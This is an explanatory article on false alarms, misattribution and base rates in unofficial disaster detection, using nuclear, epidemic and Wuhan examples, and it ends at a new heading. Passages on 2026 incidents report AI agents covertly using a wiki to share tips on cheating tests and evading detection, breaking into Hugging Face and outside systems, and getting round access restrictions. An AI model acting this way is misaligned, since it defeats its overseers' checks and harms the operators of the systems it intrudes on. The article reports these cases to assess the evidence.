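# False alarms and misattribution from unofficial disaster detection

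## Unofficial detection and the ways it goes wrong

Unofficial detection means finding or inferring an event from evidence outside the reports of the state or company responsible for it. People have used it to look for nuclear accidents, epidemics, chemical attacks, secret weapons tests and, more recently, AI incidents, in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or went beyond the limits set for it. Outsiders look because whoever runs a reactor or a laboratory holds the best evidence about an accident there and often has the most to lose by releasing it. In April 1986, radiation monitors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, picked up contamination from an accident that the Soviet government had not announced. The plant's staff had to rule out a leak at Forsmark before anyone looked for a source to the east.

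Some of the people who search for disasters work for governments and treaty bodies. *Chemical and radioanalytical investigations of 106Ru-containing air filters from Vienna* describes how the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty developed alongside national networks meant to detect undeclared releases, such as the Windscale and Kyshtym accidents of 1957. Others are seismologists, epidemiologists who scan news and rumour for outbreaks, companies that sell satellite images or location data, and volunteers on internet forums. Open-source (OSINT) investigators rely on public material such as video, satellite images, posts and records. All these groups have found real disasters, but they have also reported events that never happened and blamed people who were not involved in real ones.

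### Three claims in one accusation

Someone who accuses a party of hiding a disaster is claiming that the disaster happened, that the party caused it, and that the party is hiding it. Good evidence for the first claim tends to make the other two seem better supported than they are.

The radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in the autumn of 2017 shows the difference between the three unusually clearly. Monitoring stations in many countries found ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about a year. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* gives European readings from 0.8 microbecquerels to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second) and adds detections by Hungary's own stations. So many instruments, run by so many governments, found ruthenium that the readings must have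 come from a real release and not a faulty detector.

The readings alone did not show who had released the ruthenium. Atmospheric modellers traced the cloud back to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses (chemically separates) spent nuclear fuel. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) then measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium on an air filter that had run in Vienna from 28 September to 4 October 2017, and on four filters from before and after. Those four matched natural ruthenium, but the isotope ratios on the September–October filter differed from natural ones by tens of per cent, far more than any natural process can produce in so heavy an element.

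The mix of ruthenium isotopes also indicated the type of fuel. Late in the life of civilian reactor fuel, more than half of the fissions come from plutonium-239 that has built up in it, while in fuel irradiated briefly to make weapons plutonium, most come from uranium-235. The two produce different proportions of ruthenium isotopes. Those on the Vienna filter were consistent with spent civilian fuel from a VVER, a Russian-designed reactor. Many countries run VVERs, but very few plants reprocess fuel, and Mayak routinely handles fuel from the VVER-440 type. Hopp and colleagues concluded that the release most likely came from Mayak. Other researchers had already ruled out earlier suggestions that the source was in Romania or was a radioactive battery on a burning satellite.

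Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns Mayak, announced that no incident had occurred at any of its sites. If Hopp and colleagues are right, the announcement was false. But it was a lie only if Rosatom knew it was false, and nobody can tell from an air filter what managers in the Urals knew, or when. Proving concealment would take other evidence, such as an internal log, a witness, or an order to keep quiet.

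Accusations against companies also combine two claims, that something happened and that a particular party was responsible. In September 2026 the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents (programs in which an AI model browses and posts on its own) had taken over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) sets out the evidence. More than 15,000 publicly readable edits showed the activity itself. About half of the account names referred to OpenAI, which suggested its involvement, but anyone can choose such a name. OpenAI's own confirmation was much stronger evidence that its agents were responsible.

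The evidence of concealment was weaker and is still disputed. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than what the employees alleged. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints a fuller statement, in which the company gave an innocent explanation for its silence. It said it saw the episode as another instance of misalignment (an AI system's failure to follow human intentions), like others it had already described in its research publications, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. Nolan adds that the European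 Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date. So OpenAI told a regulator at some point but did not tell the public. Whether that amounts to hiding the episode depends on what its executives intended and whom they had a duty to inform, and the wiki edits are not evidence of either.

People can also detect an incident days before they can attribute it. When agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company published a description of an autonomous attacker and said it did not know which model was driving it. Scientific American reported that OpenAI investigated and then announced that the agent was its own.

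### Kinds of error

A *false alarm* is a report of a disaster when nothing happened or the event was ordinary. In 1997, for example, American officials suspected that a tremor was a secret Russian nuclear test, but it turned out to be an earthquake under the Kara Sea. *Misattribution* is blaming the wrong person, group, state or cause for an event that did happen, as when people wrongly traced the ruthenium cloud to Romania. A false alarm gets the first claim wrong and misattribution gets the second wrong, and people can make either mistake in good faith.

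A *fabricated accusation* is one whose makers know that it is false or do not care whether it is true. The standard example is the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that blamed the United States for creating the AIDS virus.

A *premature report* is made before there is enough evidence to support it, though it may still prove correct. After the DseWiki story broke, volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed much of the list and that most of the sites had no known link to any company. Anyone who repeated the list as 14 proven OpenAI incidents was reporting prematurely. An *unresolved dispute* is one that the available evidence cannot settle, such as whether OpenAI's executives told staff to keep quiet.

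Real cases do not always fit one category. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described agents that had collected digital passcodes left exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI website. The site held public crime statistics, and the researchers stated that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database and had only got round restrictions on automated visitors. A headline saying the FBI had been hacked would have been a false alarm based on a real event. Such reports are harder to retract than pure inventions because part of the story holds up when checked.

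### How many alarms are real

Even careful people with good methods raise mostly false alarms when the event they are looking for is rare. The proportion of false alarms depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* of a check is the share of real events it catches. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-events it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of all screened signals that come from a real event of the kind sought. Together, these determine the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, which is what someone with an alarm wants to know.

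Suppose that a group screens 10,000 signals, which might be odd tremors, rumours of illness or suspicious posts, and that 1 in 200 comes from a real event. That makes 50 real events and 9,950 non-events. The group's check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 45 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the 9,950, which is about 498. The group now has about 543 alarms, of which 45 are real, a positive predictive value of 8%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

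positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A 5% false-alarm rate means that 5% of non-events trigger an alarm. There are 199 non-events for every real event, so this rate produces about ten false alarms per real event. The usual mistake is to think it means that 95% of alarms are correct.

The same arithmetic applied in 2017, when Welsh police used facial-recognition cameras to scan the crowd for a football final in Cardiff. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports that the software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 as possible matches to people the police wanted, and that 2,297 of those flags were wrong. The software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd, but 93% of its alarms were false.

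One remedy is to check only the signals that are more likely to be real. Doctors, for example, usually test for a rare disease only in patients with symptoms, who are more likely to have it. If the group in the example first discards the signals with an obvious ordinary explanation, and 1 in 20 of the rest is real, the same check will produce alarms that are correct about 49% of the time.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a hit, which matters a good deal for AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The tally included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused any real-world harm. Companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests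 or more, and odd behaviour in 1% of half a million runs would produce 5,000 incidents. Somebody searching for odd behaviour by AI agents will therefore find plenty of it, but most of it will be false alarms for somebody searching for a concealed catastrophe.

The other remedy is to add a second check. If it has the same rates as the first and is independent, meaning that an error in one check doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, it confirms about 40 of the 45 real events and passes only 5% of the 498 false alarms, about 25. Roughly 65 alarms pass both checks, and 62% of them are real. A few more real events are missed, because the two checks together catch 81% of them, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

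If the second check only repeats the first, as when another newspaper rewrites the same wire story or a second analyst uses the same satellite image and assumptions, it confirms all 543 alarms and the positive predictive value stays at 8%. The case still looks twice as strong to anyone counting sources. Most real corroboration falls between this and an independent check. If half of the false alarms that pass the first check also pass the second, the positive predictive value rises only to 14%, so that much overlap in what can fool the two checks removes most of the benefit.

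The lines of evidence in the ruthenium case were close to independent. A mistake about the winds of September 2017 would have spoiled the modelling but not changed the isotopes on the Vienna filter. In the AI cases of 2026, the sources depended on one another. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that logs AI incidents from news reports with machine-written summaries, and it logged the DseWiki incident at least twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The researchers had documented activity from mid-May 2026. A reader who found both entries might count one incident as two.

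Shared origins can be hard to spot. Between late July and September 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that the tests all belonged to one contractor, Irregular, which called the breaches a single issue and had told all four companies in late July. The intrusions were real, but because the four announcements had one cause, they are much weaker evidence of how often such tests go wrong than four independent announcements would be.

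The threshold for acting is a separate question because it depends on the action. An 8% chance may be high enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify a public accusation.

### What a denial is worth

Accused parties usually deny the accusation, and the denial is rarely strong evidence either way, though people on both sides treat it as such. Evidence changes a probability only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that every innocent party denies a charge and that 95 of 100 guilty ones do too. An accusation with a 62% chance of being true before the denial then has a 61% chance after it. Responding that "they would say that" doesn't support the accusation either, because an innocent party would also deny it.

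After the ruthenium release, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked 43 member states in the region whether they knew of a cause. None reported an event that could account for it. If the source was in one of those countries, that country's answer was wrong, but nothing in its wording distinguished it from the other 42. The answer may still have been honest, since a government can be unaware of what happened at its own plant. Admissions are more credible than denials because innocent parties seldom confess to disasters. OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attacker was its own agent was credible for that reason.

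A denial is useful when it includes a claim that outsiders can test. An official of the Russian Academy of Sciences' nuclear safety institute argued that if Mayak had been the source, the soil around it would have held hundreds of thousands of times the normal concentration. Anyone allowed into the area could have checked this by taking soil samples.

The Soviet account of the 1979 anthrax epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk could also be tested, but outsiders had to wait more than a decade to do so. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, doubted the American case. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he did so partly because the intelligence rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors and because an American professor living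 in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In the 1980s Meselson called the Soviet explanation "plausible", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. He was right that the evidence for a laboratory leak was thin, but that was not evidence that meat had caused the epidemic.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. That year and the next, Meselson and colleagues went to the city and worked out where the victims had been. If tainted meat had been the cause, cases should have appeared wherever people bought it. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and that livestock had died further out along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak.

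## Outbreak rumours: ProMED, GPHIN and HealthMap

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk thirteen years after the epidemic there. Today, a government suspected of hiding an outbreak may face questions within days. Several organisations search the world's news for signs of disease, and since 2007 a treaty has obliged governments to answer when the World Health Organization (WHO) asks about a rumour. Epidemiologists use the term event-based surveillance for looking for outbreaks in news stories, posts and informal reports instead of waiting for routine case counts. Rumours usually arrive sooner than case counts but are much less reliable.

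### From news story to alert

ProMED is an email service that began in 1994 and belongs to the International Society for Infectious Diseases. Its expert moderators read news stories, official notices and tips from correspondents, and send the ones that matter to anyone who subscribes. When moderators can't tell what a report means, they post it as a request for information. The best-known example is ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), dated 30 December. It contained a machine translation of a Chinese news item about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which turned out to be COVID-19.

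The Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) started in 1997. Its software scans news wires, newspapers and journals around the clock, and analysts then select and sort what it finds. Grein, Kamara and colleagues (2000) reported in *Rumors of disease in the global village* that in its early years GPHIN covered about 600 sources and did most of WHO's searching of electronic media. They also warned that the quality of its reports varied considerably.

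HealthMap, which began at Harvard in 2006, uses software to collect articles from news aggregators such as Google News, posts from ProMED and alerts from official bodies. An algorithm filters out items that are not about disease, and programs do most of the sorting and translating, with some human checking.

WHO's own platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), launched in November 2017 with other public health organisations, pools several of these feeds. It collects news, social media, government websites, blogs and the output of other systems, including HealthMap, and removes duplicates. Language-processing software then helps analysts find the items worth reading. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes EIOS as one of WHO's main channels for picking up possible threats.

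The systems also draw reports from one another. A television report can become a ProMED post, which HealthMap collects and passes to EIOS, so an analyst can see the same rumour three times.

### How WHO checks a rumour

Hamblion and colleagues, who work for WHO, give a worked example. An analyst in Geneva finds a news article in EIOS about an unexpected number of deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of "country X". She suspects cholera, so she looks for other reports of the event and compares the numbers with past years. Cholera doesn't usually occur in that part of the country, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. WHO's cholera specialists agree that the article deserves a follow-up.

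The analyst can then discard the item, watch it for up to a week or two, or treat it as a true signal and ask for verification. In the example she asks for verification and sends the information through WHO's regional office to its country office, where staff speak to the health ministry. The ministry confirms the report the next day. Over the following two or three days WHO assesses the risk and then informs other governments on a closed website. It publishes a public notice when cases keep rising.

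Article 9 of WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) lets WHO use unofficial reports, but WHO must assess them and try to get verification from the state concerned before acting on them. It must also make the information it received available to member states, and may keep the source confidential only where that is "duly justified", which matters to a doctor who reports an outbreak against a government's wishes.

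A formal request goes to the state's National IHR Focal Point, an office that every state must keep reachable at all times. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply to or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information is available. A state may have little information on the first day, so it can meet the deadline with an answer that contains few details.

If the event could become an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it. If the state declines, under the 2005 text WHO "may" share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough, taking the state's views into account. In June 2024, member states changed "may" to "should", in an amendment reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The 2024 amendments took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025, and South Centre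 (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that they gave WHO no new powers. Article 10 does not authorise WHO to punish a government that stays silent or to send inspectors uninvited.

The obvious weakness is that WHO questions the party that may be hiding something. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* describes how WHO's Western Pacific office followed up rumours of bird flu. For every rumour, an officer emailed or telephoned WHO's office in the country, which asked the national health authorities. Those authorities had to show that they had investigated properly before anyone classed the rumour as correct or incorrect. WHO sometimes helped by testing samples or shipping them to laboratories.

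Because a government must show that it investigated, its answer is more useful than a bare denial, particularly if samples are sent abroad. WHO can also ask its own staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, and its contacts in other UN agencies and aid organisations. According to Hamblion and colleagues, it can verify a signal through these networks and report on the event before the government answers. This works best where aid workers and foreign staff can move freely, but a government determined to hide an epidemic can restrict their movement.

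### How often the alarms are wrong

Grein and colleagues reviewed the outbreak rumours that WHO pursued between July 1997 and July 1999. WHO circulated 246 outbreak reports to about 800 health officials and other subscribers. It first heard of 71% of them from unofficial sources such as the press, email groups and charities. Only two of the 246 (0.8%) later proved impossible to substantiate.

That figure makes rumours look far more reliable than they are, because WHO had already discarded most of the reports it received. WHO also followed up 69 reports that it did not circulate. Four of these were unsubstantiated, including two of smallpox, a disease eradicated two decades earlier. Seven more were never resolved. The remaining 58 did not qualify as outbreaks or did not matter internationally.

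The two groups together contain 315 reports, of which WHO failed to substantiate six, or about 2%. If a false alarm means any report that did not lead to an outbreak of international importance, the 58 also count, and the share rises to 20% without counting the seven unresolved cases as false alarms. Some of the 58 were real illnesses of purely local concern. Neither percentage covers the rumours that WHO never followed up, which Grein and colleagues noted greatly outnumbered the ones it selected.

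*Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) measured how many real outbreaks the systems catch. The reference was the French public health institute's weekly international bulletin for 2010, which listed only verified events. Excluding follow-ups, global overviews and non-infectious events left 86 events in 46 countries. Two of the institute's epidemiologists then searched six systems for the first mention of each event. Of the 86 events, 84 appeared in at least one system before they appeared in the bulletin.

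| System | Who does most of the sorting | Found the event at all | Found it before the bulletin | Found it before the bulletin without copying another system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus (US) | analysts | 92% | 71% | 70% |
| BioCaster (Japan) | software | 92% | 73% | 43% |
| GPHIN (Canada) | analysts | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| HealthMap (US) | software, some human checks | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| MedISys (EU) | software | 94% | 78% | 51% |
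| ProMED (US) | analysts | 93% | 72% | 71% |

HealthMap appears to be the best early detector only if one counts the signals it took from the other systems. About 39% of its first signals came from another system in the study, compared with 1% for ProMED. After adjusting for language, region and disease, Barboza and colleagues found that systems with human moderators were 53% more likely to detect an event early from their own sources. An organisation that replaced its moderators with an aggregator might not notice any loss at first, because the aggregator would still collect reports from moderators elsewhere.

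The study could not measure how many false outbreaks each system reported, because the epidemiologists searched only for events they already knew to be real. The detection rates may also be too high. The French institute used systems like these to find candidates for its bulletin, so an outbreak that all of them missed was less likely to appear there. Concealed outbreaks are the most likely to be missing from such a bulletin.

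Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, counted false positives for seasonal influenza in 24 countries. They used weekly counts of influenza reports from HealthMap (January 2013 to July 2019) and EIOS (November 2017 to December 2019). An algorithm looked for weeks when the counts jumped and later fell, and treated the period between as an epidemic. They ran the same algorithm on FluNet, WHO's record of laboratory-confirmed influenza cases. A false positive was a burst of reports with no matching epidemic in FluNet.

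Across both systems, the reports detected 175 of 238 epidemics (74%), but only 22 (9%) within two weeks of the start. The positive predictive value of the alarms varied widely between countries, from 9% to 100% for HealthMap and from 0% (Costa Rica) to 100% (Iran) for EIOS. The EIOS value was below 50% in eight countries, but with only about two years of EIOS data, a country's value could depend on two or three epidemics.

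The study shows that the volume of news about a disease is a poor guide to when an epidemic begins, but its numbers should not be applied directly to WHO's work. The algorithm counted reports that nobody read, whereas a WHO analyst would notice that a burst of stories was about a vaccine campaign or an epidemic abroad. The laboratory record was also imperfect. Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam tested so few people that FluNet could have missed a real epidemic there, and a correct alarm would then have counted as false.

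One study counted a report as a false positive if WHO could not substantiate it, while another counted a burst of news without a matching rise in laboratory cases. The French comparison did not measure false positives. An error rate for outbreak rumours therefore means little unless its definition is given with it.

### Pneumonia in northern China, November 2023

The alarm of November 2023 would be hard to classify under any of these definitions. At a press conference on 13 November, China's National Health Commission reported a rise in respiratory illness. Officials put it down to the end of COVID-19 restrictions and to familiar infections, including influenza and *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that commonly causes pneumonia in children. Volunteers on the message board FluTrackers had followed reports of mycoplasma and crowded children's clinics since the beginning of summer, according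 to *Undiagnosed pneumonia outbreak in China puts pressure on pediatric hospitals, prompts questions*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

On 21 November a Taiwanese broadcaster, FTV News, reported that sick children were overwhelming hospitals in Beijing and in Liaoning province. Parents were asking whether the authorities were hiding an epidemic, according to Al Jazeera's *China tells WHO no ‘unusual or novel pathogens’ in pneumonia outbreak* (2023). ProMED posted the story the same day, describing a widespread outbreak of an "undiagnosed respiratory illness" and asking for more information.

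The post's title caused much of the fear. ProMED titles follow a standard form, so this one, "Undiagnosed pneumonia – China (Beijing, Liaoning)", read almost exactly like the Wuhan notice of 2019. Scientists quoted in Daily Sabah's *Scientists urge caution amid fears over China pneumonia reports* said the resemblance had stirred worries that were so far unfounded. Some also pointed out that nobody had established that the illnesses were undiagnosed. The television report showed full hospitals but gave no evidence that doctors were puzzled by the illnesses.

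WHO sent China a formal request on 22 November. It asked for clinical details, laboratory results from the clusters and recent trends in known infections. WHO (2023) also announced the request in public, and its statement mentioned the Chinese briefing of 13 November and left open whether the clusters were part of the same rise. WHO normally makes such requests privately. Its China office explained that it had published this one because journalists were already asking, according to SBS's *Could China's respiratory illness spike signal a new global outbreak?*

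News outlets then covered the announcement itself. *The World Health Organization is investigating mysterious cases of pneumonia* (Prater, 2023) paired WHO's authority with the word "mysterious" in its headline, and The Telegraph's *Mystery child pneumonia outbreak reported in China hospitals* reminded readers that a ProMED alert had brought many scientists the first news of COVID-19. The ProMED post repeated the television report, and WHO was asking whether both were right, but a reader could easily take the report, the post and the WHO request for three separate warnings.

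Within the 24 hours, on 23 November, officials from China's disease control centre and doctors from Beijing Children's Hospital spoke to WHO by teleconference and provided the data. They reported a general increase in several known pathogens, but no new or unusual ones. According to *De ja vu?* (Hui, Zumla and Memish, 2023), mycoplasma cases among children had risen since May, and influenza, adenovirus and respiratory syncytial virus had surged since October.

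One part of the reply was doubtful. Chinese officials told WHO that patient numbers had not exceeded hospital capacity, The Hindu (2023) reported. That same week, Chinese state radio said one department of Beijing Children's Hospital was receiving more than 7,000 patients a day, beyond the hospital's capacity. The contradiction could support an existing suspicion of a cover-up, but it was weak evidence of a new disease because a large wave of ordinary infections would also overcrowd hospitals.

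The patients' ages gave better evidence about the pathogen. The illness mostly struck children, which suggested that adults already had some immunity to it. A new virus should have made many adults sick as well, because nobody would have been exposed to it before. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had its own staff in China, also concluded that the illnesses were not due to anything new. Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO said her organisation had been able to cross-check some of the Chinese data.

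The fullest figures came later, from Beijing's disease control centre. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Increase of respiratory illnesses among children in Beijing, China*, used records from 35 hospitals. Pneumonia consultations among children under 15 rose from 48,921 in September to 94,099 in November. Tests for a dozen pathogens pointed mainly to mycoplasma, and all 30 sequenced samples carried a mutation that makes the usual antibiotics less effective. Children who did not get better may have returned to hospital repeatedly, which would help explain the crowds. This evidence comes from the accused government, so it should count for less than an outsider's, but it agrees with the age pattern and with similar mycoplasma surges in Europe that winter.

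The surge was real, but the suggestion of a new disease was wrong. WHO could have recorded a verified outbreak under the criteria that Grein and colleagues described, while anyone screening for the next pandemic would have recorded a false alarm. ProMED's post was accurate about the hospitals but premature in calling the illness undiagnosed. Those who suspected a cover-up overlooked a press conference held eight days earlier.

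The alarm continued after China's reply. On 1 December five US senators asked President Biden to ban travel from China because of an "unknown pathogen". According to *Respiratory Illnesses in Children in China Not So ‘Mysterious’* (2023), an article by FactCheck.org, the senators relied on WHO's statement of 22 November in their letter and left out China's reply the next day. Commentators online connected the Chinese cases to a cluster of 145 childhood pneumonias in Warren County, Ohio. Health officials there had found several common pathogens and no link to any other outbreak.

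### What a false alarm costs

People who defend noisy systems argue that asking a government about a rumour takes little effort compared with the harm of missing an epidemic. The argument is sound as far as it goes. If the burden of asking is *c* and the harm from an epidemic missed because nobody asked is *L*, it is worth asking whenever the chance that the rumour is true exceeds *c*/*L*. If *L* is 10,000 times *c*, a rumour with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true is worth a phone call, although nearly all such calls will find no epidemic.

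*Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* points out that a "false positive" is often a real illness that is not new or internationally important, and that patients still benefit from a quick response. The mycoplasma wave in Beijing was one example.

The formula doesn't account for analysts' limited time. An hour spent on one rumour is an hour taken from another, so analysts can overlook outbreaks while they pursue other reports. Ganser and colleagues retrieved 31,796 influenza reports from HealthMap for their 24 countries and removed 9,012 duplicates, more than a quarter of them. That left about 67 a week for one familiar disease in an eighth of the world's countries. WHO has to watch for every disease everywhere, as well as natural disasters and conflicts. Hamblion and colleagues list the growing volume of information among the main problems for its analysts, who already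 cover nights and weekends. There is therefore a much stronger case for collecting every rumour than for pursuing every one.

The larger difficulty is that other people act on the question. Answering a query takes a government an afternoon, but if the query is public, the country can also lose tourists and exports. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* lists diverted resources, social disruption and unwarranted sanctions among the harms of false rumours. These harms fall mainly on developing countries, which have the most outbreaks and the least capacity to show quickly that a rumour is wrong. China could hold a teleconference with its leading children's hospital within a day of the request. A country with few laboratories might need weeks to respond, and other countries could impose travel bans before then.

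The International Health Regulations are meant to limit this damage. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) explains that, under Article 43, a state's health measures must not restrict travel and trade more than available alternatives that would protect people equally well. A state that adds measures which significantly interfere with travel must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. A ban based only on a news report of full hospitals would be hard to justify under these rules, but the duty to notify WHO does not stop a government from imposing one.

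In the 1990s, WHO circulated unconfirmed reports to its subscribers in confidence and published an outbreak only after officials had confirmed it. Critics complained that this kept the public waiting and that readers could judge rumours for themselves. Grein and colleagues replied that most health workers lacked the time and contacts to do so. The critics had a point about concealment, since a government could delay the news by refusing to confirm it. ProMED publishes reports while it is still asking for confirmation, which prevents governments from delaying the news this way, but foreign politicians and newspapers may react to an unconfirmed report in ways that harm the country.

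Harsh reactions to false alarms can cause the concealment that these systems exist to detect. A government that expects a travel ban after any rumour of disease has a reason to delay answering questions about it, or to stop its doctors from talking to reporters.

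## Wuhan, 2020: car parks, phone signals and a pollution map

Outbreak trackers start from reports that people are ill. In the first half of 2020, when many people suspected China of hiding the start or scale of the COVID-19 epidemic, several groups abroad tried to do without such reports by using proxies, which are measurable things that tend to rise and fall with something the observer can't measure. They used cars outside hospitals as a proxy for patients, phone signals for laboratory staff, and sulphur dioxide for cremations. In each case, somebody inferred a hidden event in Wuhan from data that could not support it.

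### Cars outside hospitals

Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China*, looked for signs that the virus had been spreading before the first known cases of December 2019. Members of the team, which included researchers from HealthMap, had already used car counts to track respiratory illness in Latin America and searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, to track influenza.

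A company called RS Metrics counted the cars in archived satellite images. From 111 images, taken between January 2018 and April 2020, it obtained 140 counts for the car parks of six Wuhan hospitals. Weekdays are busier than weekends, so the researchers scaled each count:

relative count = cars on the day / that hospital's average for weekdays, Saturdays or Sundays

They then drew a smooth curve through the points. It rose steeply from August 2019 and peaked in December. Baidu searches for "cough" rose every winter with influenza, but searches for "diarrhea" climbed from August 2019, which had not happened in earlier years. Nsoesie and colleagues took the curve and the diarrhea searches as support for an early start to the epidemic, but wrote that they could not confirm any link to the virus.

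The team posted the paper in a Harvard repository before peer review. Folmer and Margolin's *Satellite data suggests coronavirus may have hit China earlier* (2020) covered it for ABC News and quoted the lead researcher, John Brownstein, who was also an ABC contributor, as saying, "Something was happening in October." Fox News ran a segment, and President Trump's tweet of a Fox item drew more than three million views.

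There were too few counts to support the curve. In *Comment on "Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan"*, Chen, Du and colleagues read the published graph and found 7, 8, 10, 23, 24 and 37 points for the six hospitals up to early April 2020. That is 109 counts in about 27 months, or fewer than one per hospital per month. The smoothing method fits each stretch of the curve to a chosen share of the points, and Nsoesie and colleagues had used 40%. When Chen and colleagues used 30%, two more peaks appeared, at the end of 2018 and in mid-2019. At 80%, the peak of late 2019 disappeared.

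Chen and colleagues also tested the curve against the Wuhan lockdown, which began on 23 January 2020. The raw counts drop on that day, but the smoothed curve begins to fall at the start of December, more than seven weeks too early. The smoothed curve is therefore no use for dating an unknown event to August.

The satellite images also had problems. Nsoesie and colleagues said they had excluded any in which trees, shadows or construction made counting difficult. BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) compared two images of Hubei Women and Children's Hospital that the media had received. In October 2018 tall buildings hid part of the parking area, but a year later the satellite was at a different angle and the same spaces were visible, so a count would have risen even if the number of cars had not. Chen and colleagues saw the same fault in the pictures ABC published, but could not tell whether Nsoesie's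 team had used them in its analysis.

The same hospital may also have gained parking spaces. In *Why can we say Harvard study on coronavirus claim full of loopholes* (2020), the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN cited staff and residents who said building work had turned part of the site into a temporary car park in 2019. The hospital supplied 24 of the 109 counts, and according to Chen and colleagues it has no department for adult lung disease.

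The search data were even weaker. The paper's Chinese search term for "diarrhea" means "symptom of diarrhoea", which few people type. The BBC found that searches for the ordinary word fell from August 2019 until the outbreak. Benjamin Rader, one of the lead authors, replied that the team had chosen the phrase because it best matched confirmed COVID-19 cases and because Baidu suggested it as a related term. Brownstein added in The Harvard Crimson's *'Misleading to the Public'* that a native Mandarin speaker had vetted every term. These replies don't justify the inference, because a phrase that followed cases in 2020 need not have followed illness in 2019. Chen and colleagues also found that searches for the phrase had risen across China in August 2019, even more visibly than in Wuhan.

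A comparison with other places might have exposed the problem before publication. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint looking at hospital traffic and search engine data*, Paul Digard, a virologist at the University of Edinburgh, asked for the same analysis of cities outside the region. The team already had some data for comparison, 117 car counts from a market and two railway stations in Wuhan. The paper reports that traffic at those sites fell after the lockdown, but not whether it had risen the previous autumn. If it had, the likely cause was more cars in Wuhan generally.

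Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the conclusion "ridiculous, incredibly ridiculous", according to DW's *COVID-19 may have been spreading since August*. Medical Xpress' *Beijing lambastes Harvard coronavirus study as 'disinformation'* (2020) reports that China then called the paper proof of a disinformation campaign. That charge implies that the paper was fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that its authors described their method and admitted that they could not identify the cause of the traffic. The paper was premature. The Chinese rebuttals on points of detail deserved more attention. Anybody could test CGTN's claim that searches for "diarrhea" had fallen, and the BBC's own search confirmed it.

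### Phones at the laboratory

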